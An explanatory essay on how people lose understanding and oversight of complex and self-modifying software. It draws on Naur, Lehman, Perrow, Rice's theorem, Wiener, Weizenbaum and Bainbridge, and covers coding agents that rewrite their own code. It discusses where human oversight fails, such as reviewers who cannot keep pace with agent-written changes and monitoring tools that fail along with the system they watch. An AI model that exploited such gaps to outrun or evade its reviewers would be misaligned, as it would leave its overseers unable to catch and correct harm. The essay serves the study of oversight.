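# Losing understanding and oversight of complex, self-modifying software

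## What it takes to understand and oversee a program

The people responsible for a program have lost understanding of it when they no longer know how it works or why its makers built it that way. Large programs stay in use for decades while the people who wrote them move on. The parts of these programs run on many machines at once, and other programs increasingly write or alter their code.

Losing understanding of a program matters mainly for oversight, because someone has to notice when the program is doing harm, recognise it as harm, and stop it. They can do this without understanding everything about the program. Following one small change to a real program is the easiest way to see how much understanding they need, and what kind.

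### From source code to running machines

*Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of an ordinary change to OkHttp, a free Java library that Android apps and other programs use to fetch data over the web. OkHttp's developers removed support for ALPN, an extension to the web's encryption protocol through which a program sends a server a list of the other protocols it can handle.

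The change began as source code, the text that programmers write and read. All the source code of one system or organisation is its codebase. A developer deleted some logic from the file Platform.java, and the project's version control system stored the difference as a commit, with a short message from the developer. Many projects require code review before this step, in which somebody other than the author examines the proposed change, submitted as a pull request. A reviewer can read every line before and after the change, but has to work out or test what the lines will do when they run. As Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a passing test checks only selected behaviour.

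The next step is the compiler, which turns source code into the binary a machine runs. (Java's compiler produces an intermediate code, which another program translates on the device.) A specialist can slowly examine a binary, but it lacks the programmers' comments and is no longer readable as text. Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025), in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, note that most users and companies download free software as a ready-made binary instead of compiling the source, and that proving which source a binary came from is hard. Their remedy is the reproducible build, in which independent people compile the same source with the same tools and check that every bit of the result matches.

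To check that a program was built from its published source code, someone can rebuild it and compare the two binaries. These can differ even when the source is the same, because compilers and packaging tools insert the time of day, random orderings and the names of local folders. Timestamps account for 127 of 422 documented causes of mismatch. By November 2023, 95.2 percent of the packages in the Bookworm release of Debian, a widely used Linux system, were reproducible, compared with 75.8 percent for Arch Linux. A perfect match doesn't show that the compiler can be trusted. Programmers normally build a new compiler with the binary of an older one, so they have to trust some binary at the start.

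Suppose a company ships an app with the new OkHttp. The app on the phone and the company's servers make up a distributed system, a program whose parts run on several machines and coordinate over a network. Nobody can understand such a system just by reading its code, because its behaviour also depends on which version of Android each phone runs, what the server supports, and what else is happening at that moment. So engineers watch measurements, such as the share of requests that fail and how long responses take.

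Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* describes the usual precaution for updating an online service, which is to send a small share of traffic to the new version first and compare it with the version handling the rest. In the worked example, a faulty version fails 20 percent of its requests but receives only 5 percent of the traffic, so the overall failure rate is 1 percent. The errors barely show in the overall graph, and engineers have to split the figures by version to find them. Even then, the cause can be unclear, because a rise in "not found" errors may mean that users followed a bad link or that the server wrongly stopped serving a page.

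### What, how and why

Program comprehension means working out what code does, how and why, well enough for the task at hand. It takes up much of a programmer's day. A field study by Xia and colleagues, reviewed in Wyrich's *Source Code Comprehension* (2023), tracked 78 professionals at two Chinese companies and estimated that they spent about 58 percent of their time on it. Through this work, programmers build a mental model, a working picture of what a system does and why, which they use to predict its behaviour.

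The OkHttp change shows how much the three kinds of understanding can differ. Understanding what changed is simple, since the component just stopped offering ALPN to servers. Understanding how it now behaves requires tracing which code still runs on which kind of device after the deletion. Understanding why the developers made the change requires knowing that, on Android 4.4, a function ALPN relied on was unsafe when several threads used it at once, which could cause a crash.

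The developer's commit message gave only the aim, "Dropping ALPN support". To find the reason, a newcomer would have to read a comment in the file and two issue reports (public notes about a problem). One of the reports also includes the workarounds the developers had considered. A programmer who never found those reports might well add ALPN back as an obvious improvement, test it on a newer phone, and bring back the crashes.

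Sun and colleagues traced the reasons for 63 commits in five well-known Java projects and found them scattered across different types of record. Commit messages mostly contained the goal of a change, while the need behind it and the rejected alternatives appeared more often in issue reports and pull requests. No single type of record consistently contained everything. If anything, the sample overstates how well reasons are recorded, because the researchers excluded very large changes and changes that bundled several purposes in order to study commits whose reasons were more likely to be on record.

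Knowing how a program works also helps programmers change it. Wyrich recounts an experiment by Littman and colleagues in which some programmers systematically traced how the parts of a program interact when it runs, while others read only what seemed relevant to their task. The systematic readers were more successful at modifying the program.

A team can keep the first kind of understanding and lose the other two. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes a student team on an entrepreneurship course that had been shipping features quickly. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) describes the same risk with AI-written code, which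 a developer may integrate successfully without knowing which business rules must always hold.

The usual name for this condition is cognitive debt, though some authors prefer comprehension debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their present or future work requires. What the work requires is the important part of the definition, because software development has never required any one person to understand a whole system, as Storey stresses. It requires that somebody on the team can fill each gap when it matters. Code review helps because it spreads understanding as well as catching mistakes.

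Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts and other practitioner sources and concluded that the debt can build up unnoticed even when the code works and its tests pass. They chose sources that discuss the problem and did not count how often each complaint appears, so their review describes the debt but can't show how common it is. Direct measurements, such as the one in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), are still rare.

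### Four meanings of self-modifying software

Self-modifying software, in the broad sense, is software whose code or behaviour can be changed by programs, including itself, and not only by people. The term covers four rather different things.

In the oldest and narrowest sense of self-modification, a program overwrites its own instructions while it runs, usually to gain speed, or generates new instructions and executes them. Java systems commonly generate new instructions by translating the most frequently used parts of a program into machine instructions while it runs. People can still read the source code, but it no longer shows exactly what the machine is executing.

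Automated tools can also reconfigure a system without changing its source code. Google advises that computers, not people, should carry out deployments, and its chapter describes tools that compare the new version's error rate with the old one's and pause or reverse the release if the two differ too much. An engineer who has read the entire codebase may therefore still not know which version was handling requests at a given time.

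Learning and evolution produce programs differently, by selecting for good results. A learning procedure adjusts a program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs score well. An evolutionary procedure generates variants and keeps the ones that score well. As a result, there may be no designer's reason for the way a program is built, and the only explanation may be that it beat other variants on some test.

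Finally, some coding agents edit their own codebase. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human direction. Its language model is surrounded by ordinary software (tools, stored instructions, control logic), which the agent can also edit. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) presents an agent that works on its own full Python codebase. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) combines self-editing with evolution. In each round, the procedure picks an agent and passes the logs of its failed tasks to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and proposes a change. The procedure then asks the agent to make that change to itself.

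Zhou and colleagues distinguish changes to the program under construction from changes to the agent that constructs it. A bad change to the agent can do wider damage than a bad patch to one program because it can affect the agent's later work on any project. They sort changes to the agent by depth, from assets such as stored notes and tools, through the architecture that controls its work, to the model's parameters. Deeper changes can influence more decisions and are harder to attribute or reverse.

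When an agent's software is kept in an ordinary repository, people can read each edit the agent makes to itself before they evaluate the result. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes such an arrangement, and adds that inspecting the edits does not establish what the edited agent can do. A reviewer of the OkHttp change had a milder version of this problem, because they could read the whole change but still had to work out how the code would behave.

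### Seeing, judging and stopping in time

Human oversight is the ability of responsible people to see what a system does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. Any one of these can fail while the others work. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal, for example, can fail in each way. If the instructor is looking down at a phone when a child steps off the kerb, experience and a working pedal don't help. An instructor newly arrived from abroad may see a road sign but not know that it forbids entry. And an instructor who sees the child and understands the danger can't stop the car in time if the pedal has come loose or the car is already too close.

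*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out the conditions more formally. The overseer needs causal power (an action that really changes the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to choose that action), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A stop button that does not work gives only the appearance of causal power, and an override available for a split second is effectively the same. Self-control includes attention, so if supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails no matter how good the displays are.

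A related weakness is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists have measured this bias in people who supervise machines. It is most likely with systems that nearly always work, because their supervisors can reasonably focus on other things.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. How quickly an overseer must act depends on the job. A radiologist correcting an AI-generated report must act before the patient is harmed, while a developer watching for a slow decline in accuracy may work from weeks of data. They also warn of an illusion of control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

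None of this requires complete knowledge. The driving instructor doesn't need to know how the engine works, and a worker who presses the stop button when a factory robot is about to hit a colleague doesn't need to know anything about its control software. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer may be ignorant of some aspects of the situation, provided they know enough to reduce the risk. Software engineers rely on this constantly. When a release goes wrong, they restore the previous version and look for the defect afterwards because, as Google notes, looking for it during the outage would almost certainly prolong the trouble for users.

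But somebody has to know that stopping is safe. If the company with the OkHttp app saw connection errors after its update and went back to the old version, the crashes on Android 4.4 would return, and phones that had already installed the update would keep it until their owners installed another. People can often stop a program if they know only what it does. To repair it, they need to know how it works, and to tell a defect from a precaution, they need to know why the code is there. So a team with a lot of cognitive debt may still be able to stop its program but lose most of its ability to correct it.

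Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and none can replace the others. Theories give reasons to expect understanding to lag behind software, but they don't establish how often it does. Experiments on supervisors and programmers can isolate a cause, usually in short tasks. According to Wyrich, most of the few studies that compare common measures of code comprehension find that the measures do not correlate, so two experiments on "understanding" may have measured different things. Project records cover decades but include only what people wrote down. Experiments with self-changing programs establish that a behaviour is possible under the experimental conditions. Incident reports reconstruct single failures in detail without showing how common they are. Novels, essays and scenarios can make a mechanism vivid or spell out its assumptions. They are evidence of what their writers feared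 or expected, and other sources are needed to establish whether it happens.

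## Theories of why understanding falls behind the software

### Knowledge that stays with the programmers

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding of how the program handles some activity in the world. He called this understanding a theory, and regarded code and documents as secondary to it. He argued that when programmers leave, their organisation loses this understanding, although it normally keeps the code and documents.

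In his main example, one group had written a good compiler for a programming language, and a second group wanted to extend the language modestly and run the compiler on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Yet several of its major proposals for adding the extensions made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. They relied on patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The first group saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

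The second group succeeded with advice from the original group. Other programmers in the same organisation later took over the compiler without any help from the original group. About ten years on, a member of that group learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that many shapeless additions had made it entirely ineffective.

Naur draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person with a theory can do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of code deals with and why it is written that way. The programmer can also see how best to change the program to meet a new demand, which depends on noticing that the demand resembles something the program already does. Naur held that nobody can write down rules for recognising such resemblances, any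 more than for recognising a face. The compiler's documents described its facilities, but the second group still had to recognise when those facilities could solve a new problem.

On this view, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results for years, and people notice that it is dead only when they ask for a change that nobody can make intelligently. Newcomers can keep a program alive if they work closely with people who already know it, much as a student learns an instrument from a teacher. Naur considered it strictly impossible to recover the theory from documents alone, although he conceded that a new team rarely starts with no other knowledge. He advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch, which would probably cost no more.

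The compiler story shows that good documents weren't enough for one motivated group, which is weaker than Naur's claim that no documents ever could be. He also relied on his own experience and that of people he knew, without measuring anything. In the OkHttp example, the developers wrote down why they had removed ALPN, and a persistent newcomer could find the reason. Documents are least useful for answering questions that their writers didn't foresee.

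Storey applies Naur's idea to AI-written code. Writing code by hand is slow and forces programmers to think, so they build at least a partial mental model of the program, but they can accept generated code without building one. One of her suggested repairs is to have an agent reimplement a feature with different tests or design elements, now that generating code takes little effort. This resembles Naur's advice to start again, but Naur's new team would have gained its theory by solving the problem itself. If an agent solves it for them, the team may just have a second unfamiliar program to learn.

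### Programs that have to keep changing

Naur assumed that programs change. Meir Lehman spent decades studying how they change, beginning with a confidential study at IBM in 1969. He proposed three laws in 1974, based on a single IBM operating system, and later extended and reworded them (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013, *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*). *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* (Lehman, 1996) lists eight. The laws apply only to programs that do a job in the real world, such as running a payroll. A program that computes square roots can be finished, because its specification never changes.

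Under the law of continuing change, a program in use must keep adapting or become less and less satisfactory. This is partly because installing the program changes the work it was meant to support. A warehouse with new stock-control software may start accepting orders that it could not have handled on paper, and then need software for those too. Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, put maintenance at about 70 percent of US spending on programs in 1977.

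According to Lehman's law of increasing complexity, each change adds connections between parts without an overall plan, so later changes become harder unless programmers tidy the structure. Tidying takes time away from new features. Lehman therefore expected a program's growth to slow with age whether its programmers tidied it or not.

Two of his less famous laws bear more directly on understanding. According to the law of conservation of familiarity, the rate at which people learn limits the rate at which software grows, because everyone involved in a release has to grasp what is changing, and larger releases are harder to grasp. The law of declining quality concerns the assumptions every program contains about its surroundings. Many of these assumptions are unstated, and more become false as the world changes, so a program that has worked well for years may suddenly do something nobody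 has seen before. A programmer's mental model can therefore go out of date even if nobody touches the code.

The evidence for the laws is mixed. Herraiz and colleagues compared studies of free software, whose code anyone can examine, and found that all of them confirmed the laws of continuing change and continuing growth, but most contradicted the law of increasing complexity. Linux, for example, grew at an accelerating rate for years, although Lehman's theory predicted a slowdown. A later, more detailed study by Israeli and Feitelson found that the average complexity of Linux's functions, measured by the number of separate paths through the code, was falling. The average fell because developers kept adding small, simple functions.

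At least by these measures, software doesn't inevitably decay. But lower average complexity doesn't mean that people understand the whole program better. If a program grows from 1,000 functions to 3,000 simpler ones, each function is easier to read, but there is more to learn overall. Lehman also expected complexity to grow only if nobody worked against it, so a tidy project doesn't contradict his law. Working conditions may matter too. In a 1988 study of different versions of Unix, Pirzada found that only the commercial ones followed the laws, and blamed commercial pressure for the deterioration of their structure.

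Software often grows less evenly than Lehman expected, which makes it harder to stay familiar with the code. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) reports that data from open-source projects are mostly inconsistent with his law of smooth, self-regulating growth. Israeli and Feitelson found that familiarity with Linux carried over between minor releases but broke down at major releases because so much changed at once.

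Lehman's familiarity law also assumes that people write the changes, which is no longer always true. In another article, Lehman (1980) stressed that programs don't change spontaneously, because "People do the work". The law limits growth because programmers can't keep adding to a system much faster than they can learn about it. A coding agent can write the next change whether or not anyone has understood the last one, so understanding no longer has to limit growth. Human reviewers may become the new limit. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) cites studies in which large volumes of agent-written changes overloaded them. If an organisation responds by checking less, its software can grow well beyond what its staff know.

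### What engineers can see

Nobody can look directly at running software, so engineers type commands, read logs and graphs, and infer what the machines are doing. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* describes a "line of representation" with people and their mental models above it and the software and hardware below. Everything that crosses the line passes through a screen, a keyboard or some other interface. The report came out of a March 2017 workshop in New York, where about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University discussed three technical breakdowns.

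Woods' theorem, named after David Woods of Ohio State, is the claim that as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any one person's model of it falls rapidly. Despite its name, it is a generalisation from experience and has no mathematical proof. It is plausible because a bigger system contains more to know, and because other people keep changing the parts an engineer has already learned, so even a good model becomes outdated.

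One of the breakdowns began when engineers tried to set up a single server for testing. They changed the instructions for an automated installation tool so that it would fetch the newest version of Apache, a program that serves web pages. They believed installing one server couldn't affect the others. But a default setting applied the upgrade to the whole fleet. The tool checked for new instructions every ten minutes, and it began updating several hundred servers. The new version of Apache failed to start on them. Some monitoring tools also depended on Apache, so the engineers could see less of the system during the breakdown. The site kept running partly because the update process was broken on a few servers, which therefore kept the old version.

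The means of correcting a system can also depend on that system. Another company in the report used an automated tool to change its website up to twenty times a day. Routine maintenance introduced a fault that could have stopped the tool from working. The company treated this as a worse emergency than a site outage, because it relied on the tool to repair everything else.

The workshop's participants often described their experience as "I didn't know that it worked this way." Even so, the engineers contained all three breakdowns. They started from fragments of understanding, searched the logs, tested explanations, dropped the bad ones and revised their mental models as they went. The companies chose which cases to present and had handled them successfully, so we can't use the cases to estimate how often this works. They do show that a team with an inaccurate model can keep control if it can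 correct the model before the damage becomes serious.

### Parts, pairs and hidden links

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow identified two features that make some accidents almost unavoidable. One is interactive complexity, in which parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. This makes it harder for an overseer to judge what is happening. The other is tight coupling, in which a disturbance spreads quickly because there is little slack between one process and the next, leaving less time to stop it. The Apache failure involved a good deal of complexity but somewhat looser coupling. The tool updated the servers in stages, so the engineers had time to work while the remaining servers kept the site up.

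The number of possible interactions in a program grows faster than the number of parts. If a program has 1,000 parts and any two might affect each other, there are 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2, or 499,500, possible pairs. Doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs, to 1,999,000. A team that had to understand every pair would fall behind very early in the program's life.

Size alone doesn't make a program impossible to understand. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, observed in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems often consist of nearly independent subsystems, with strong interactions inside each one and weak interactions between them. Programmers deliberately build software this way and call the subsystems modules. If a program's 1,000 parts form 50 modules of 20, each module contains 190 pairs of parts, for a total of 9,500. Adding the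 1,225 pairs of modules gives 10,725, about 2 percent of the 499,500 possible pairs among the 1,000 parts. An engineer in charge of one module has to learn only its 190 internal pairs and its 49 possible links to other modules.

But this saving depends on the modules interacting only through their agreed connections. Engineers ignore nearly all of the 490,000 pairs of parts that sit in different modules, because the design forbids those parts to affect each other directly. If two of them do so anyway, the engineers don't know which pair to examine. Hidden links often run through something that several modules share, such as a disk, a network connection or a default setting. A failure may also require three or more parts to interact, which makes the number of possibilities far larger.

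In another of the breakdowns that SNAFUcatchers describe, a tool meant to help people oversee the system made it much harder for them to repair. A server was sending its logs to a separate program, Logstash, which began to process them erratically. Messages backed up until they filled the server's network buffer and its logging stalled. This would normally have been a minor problem, but the company's oversight tool kept a record, for audits and later reviews, of every command its operators typed. The tool wrote this record to the stalled log, so each command hung until a time limit expired. Even listing the files in a folder took minutes. The engineers examined the server, the other servers and the internal network, and considered only late in their response that a program receiving the logs might be the cause.

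One participant called this kind of hidden weakness "dark debt". Programmers who look for technical debt, the future work created by shortcuts in the code, can see it, but dark debt lies in the interactions between parts, so nobody can find it by examining the parts one at a time. It usually comes to light through a failure. SNAFUcatchers anticipate the objection that good design, code review and testing would prevent dark debt, and answer that companies had already used these methods on the systems that failed. This is a good reason not to rely on the methods completely, but it is little evidence of how well they work, because a list of outages leaves out the failures they prevented.

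Someone must also have the authority to enforce the boundaries between modules. *Large-Scale Complex IT Systems* examines systems where no one has this authority because rival organisations own the parts. It discusses the crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares dropped more than 600 points in about ten minutes and then recovered most of the loss within minutes. An official inquiry found that the crash began with a single large sale of futures, which set off complicated interactions among different firms' trading programs. The article says that no software bug caused the crash. A firm might have understood its own program perfectly and still not have foreseen the crash.

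The article distinguishes two kinds of complexity. Epistemic complexity means that people could understand the system in principle but there is too much of it to learn, and modules and better tools help with that. Inherent complexity comes from relationships that keep changing while the system runs, so engineers can't analyse them fully in advance. Simon's argument is a good answer to epistemic complexity but helps much less with inherent complexity, where overseers have to watch the running system and be ready to intervene.

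### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can examine every possible program and always answer correctly whether it has the property. The theorem does not by itself show that overseeing complex software is impossible, because it rules out only a method that works for every program.

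For the proof, suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether some input makes it print a secret password. Given any program M and an input for it, we can write a new program that runs M on that input, discards M's output, and then prints the password. The new program prints the password only if M stops, so the checker's answer would also reveal whether M stops.

Alan Turing had already proved in 1936 that no method can reveal this for every program. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which reads the text of any program and predicts whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. The contrary program then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". Given its own text, it makes the prediction about itself wrong whatever the prediction was. So the perfect stopping test can't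 exist, and neither can the password checker. The same construction works for any other property of behaviour, with a program that has the property in place of the step that prints the password. (If a program that runs forever without output already has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead.)

People may still be able to oversee complex software. The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but an overseer usually cares about only one program or a few. Someone may well be able to prove that a particular program never prints the password. A checker can also leave some cases undecided. Many compilers reject any program whose data types they can't confirm to be consistent, including some harmless ones. An organisation can similarly refuse to run code that it can't check.

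The theorem also has little to do with complexity. A program of a dozen lines can search the even numbers, starting from four, for one that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stop if it finds one. Asking whether this program ever stops is the same as asking whether Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false, which mathematicians were unable to answer for centuries. Yet it can be easy to prove that a large program never opens a network connection, for example, because it contains no instructions for doing so.

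### Proving one program correct

The best-known proof about a substantial piece of software concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls how other programs use the processor and memory. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4's code does what its specification requires. The kernel had fewer than 10,000 lines of C, but the proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years. The proof is trustworthy at that length because a computer checked every step.

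The proof depended on assumptions, for example that the hardware behaves as described, and it can't show that the specification is right. Lehman's distinction explains why a microkernel suits this method better than most software does. Its job is narrow and stable enough to specify precisely. A hospital's record system has to keep up with changes in medicine, law and the hospital itself, so a proof that it met last year's specification may be of little use this year. For systems with many owners, *Large-Scale Complex IT Systems* goes further, arguing that no definitive specification exists. It suggests estimating the probability that such a system keeps essential properties like safety.

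Narrow proofs can still help people understand large systems. If a kernel provably stops programs from altering one another's memory without permission, engineers can rule out one class of hidden links between programs. They would have to look for other links, such as two programs slowing each other down by competing for the processor.

AI has begun to reduce the labour of writing machine-checked proofs. By 2025 and 2026, language models could write some of them, and the checker accepts or rejects each step by the same rules, whoever wrote it. People still have to read the statement that the model has proved, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement is useless. If AI writes both the program and the proof, a team can be certain that its program has some property without knowing how the program works or why it was designed that way, a consequence Naur might not have welcomed.

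A proof applies to one exact program, so each time self-modifying software rewrites part of itself, somebody or something has to check whether each step of the old proof still holds. A small change inside one module may leave most of the proof intact, while a change to data that many modules share may invalidate much of it. Rice's theorem rules out an automatic test that would sort every possible change into safe and unsafe without mistakes.

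A strict organisation could reject any change that comes without its own proof, even if this meant losing some good changes. It would also have to keep the proof checker and the list of required properties where the program couldn't alter them. The best-known experiments with agents that rewrite themselves use a looser rule and judge each new version by its score on a set of tests.

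## Can people supervise machines they cannot follow?

Few organisations can prove in advance what their software will do, so most rely on people to watch it run and step in when it goes wrong. Computer scientists were arguing by 1960 about whether people can do this for a machine faster than they are.

### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But he worried that a machine can finish its task long before anyone works out what it was doing, when criticism comes too late to prevent harm. He compared this to a driver who hits a wall before having time to react. At 30 metres a second, a driver who needs a second and a half to react travels 45 metres before touching the brake.

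A working off switch doesn't solve this problem, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be healthy but who can't stand because they can't sense their body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Anyone could watch the bottles come off the line, but the owner needed sales information, which arrived too late.

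People who check software can fall behind the system that writes it. Suppose a coding agent makes one change a minute and a reviewer needs ten minutes to understand each. After eight hours the agent has made 480 changes and the reviewer has understood 48. The reviewer can keep up only by making the agent wait or by checking less carefully. If the changes take effect immediately, as orders do on a stock exchange, a harmful one may do all its damage before anyone has looked at it.

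Wiener's other concern was learning. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces won and mobility (freedom to move), each multiplied by a fixed weight. If a piece has a weight of 5 and each unit of mobility a weight of 1, a move that wins a piece but loses three units of mobility scores 5 − 3 = 2. A learning program also reviews past games and changes the weights to fit the ones it won. If it cuts the weight of a piece to 2, the same move scores −1, and the program may now avoid it. According to Wiener, programs of this kind could beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that the makers no longer had fully effective control of these programs and no longer understood many of the steps behind a decision.

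If people can't intervene in time, they have to give the machine the right goal at the start. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game leave out something the country cares about, the machine may win by those rules and still destroy the country.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine has no will and does not work by magic, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel knew well how a program could outplay its author, and he saw no need for a new kind of explanation.

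Samuel kept to this view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" (Samuel, 1962). In drafts of a commentary on one of Wiener's earlier papers, he described Wiener's fears as "largely unjustified" and complained that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings (Samuel, 1981). He also admitted in those drafts that computers had become far more complex than Wiener could have foreseen and were taking over many tasks once thought to need people.

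Samuel and Wiener were partly addressing different questions. Samuel was explaining where a machine's behaviour comes from, and Wiener was asking whether anyone would understand it in time. A skier can set off an avalanche without knowing which houses it will reach. Similarly, Samuel could be right about where the behaviour comes from without having answered Wiener.

Learning systems have since weakened one of Samuel's premises. His program adjusted the weights of a few dozen factors that he had chosen, so he could at least read the list. The makers of a modern language model choose a training procedure and a collection of text, and the procedure sets billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. The result still follows from rules the programmers specified, but they may not have intended it or been able to describe it beforehand. Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium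 for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, had already called it a "false belief" that computers can do only what they are programmed to do. He argued that people were confusing the strict grammar of a programming language with the content a programmer can express in it.

Wiener's premises also need some revision. He treated time as the main obstacle, but researchers can stop a trained model, keep an exact copy and study it for years without being able to explain a particular answer. He also assumed that people would eventually understand the machine, but if a program keeps changing itself, the version they finally understand may no longer be in use. Samuel's point about responsibility still holds, because people choose the goal, the training data and the release date.

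### Programs without authors

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, thought that Wiener's prediction had already come true by 1972, for a more ordinary reason than speed or learning. Weizenbaum (1972) observed in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* that teams of programmers spent years building the large systems that governments and armed forces relied on. By the time people started to depend on such a system, most of its original programmers had left or moved on to other work, and no person or small team could understand it any longer.

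Weizenbaum didn't think this was true of all large programs. Mathlab, an early program for doing mathematics, was based on theories that anyone could look up, so a user who thought one of its answers was wrong had either found a bug or disagreed with the mathematics. He worried about systems such as those that selected bombing targets in Vietnam. Programmers had strung together techniques until these systems worked, with no underlying theory that a user could dispute.

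Weizenbaum concluded that the systems make decisions by rules nobody knows explicitly, and that nobody dares to change them much because any substantial change is likely to break them. He also argued that people who rely on them stop feeling responsible for the results. When his father settled an argument by saying "it is written", Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine its author and disagree. But the Pentagon's systems, he wrote, had in a real sense no authors. He returned to the subject in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which has a chapter on incomprehensible programs.

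Weizenbaum's student Rosenberg (1980) refined the idea in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, arguing that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is asking and for what purpose. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. She also described how reliance turns into unjustified trust. People who can't trace how a system reached its answer must either redo the work themselves, which defeats the purpose of having the system, or accept the answer uncritically.

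Weizenbaum's claim about change was too strong. Linux has grown and changed for decades, and the engineers in the SNAFUcatchers workshop repaired systems that none of them fully understood. He did accept that the old systems could grow, and growth by addition ruined the compiler in Naur's story. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, also quotes his remark that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they are models of "very robust theories". His argument is therefore strongest against programs that people keep only because they seem to work, a description that fits most trained models fairly well.

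### Leaving people the hardest part

Wiener and Weizenbaum said little about supervisors' daily work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined that work in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits, and found that automation can make it harder.

Her argument begins with designers, who see human operators as unreliable and automate as much of the work as they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

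Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can raise a plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and makes the output swing back and forth. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. People also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

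Knowledge also fades when it isn't used. Operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators wouldn't have those skills.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

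Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Automatic systems can also hide a fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. For example, software that retries every failed request can hide a failing server.

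Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the human supervisor has an impossible task. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no person can confirm in real time that each decision is right. The supervisor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if the company automated the job because human judgement wasn't good enough, it isn't clear what the supervisor's judgement is worth.

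She did offer remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Since no one can simulate an unknown fault, simulator training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Where stopping is cheap and simple, the plant should stop automatically. Where a failure develops within seconds, the response must also be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. If people must check a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Systems that rarely fail may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at stepping in.

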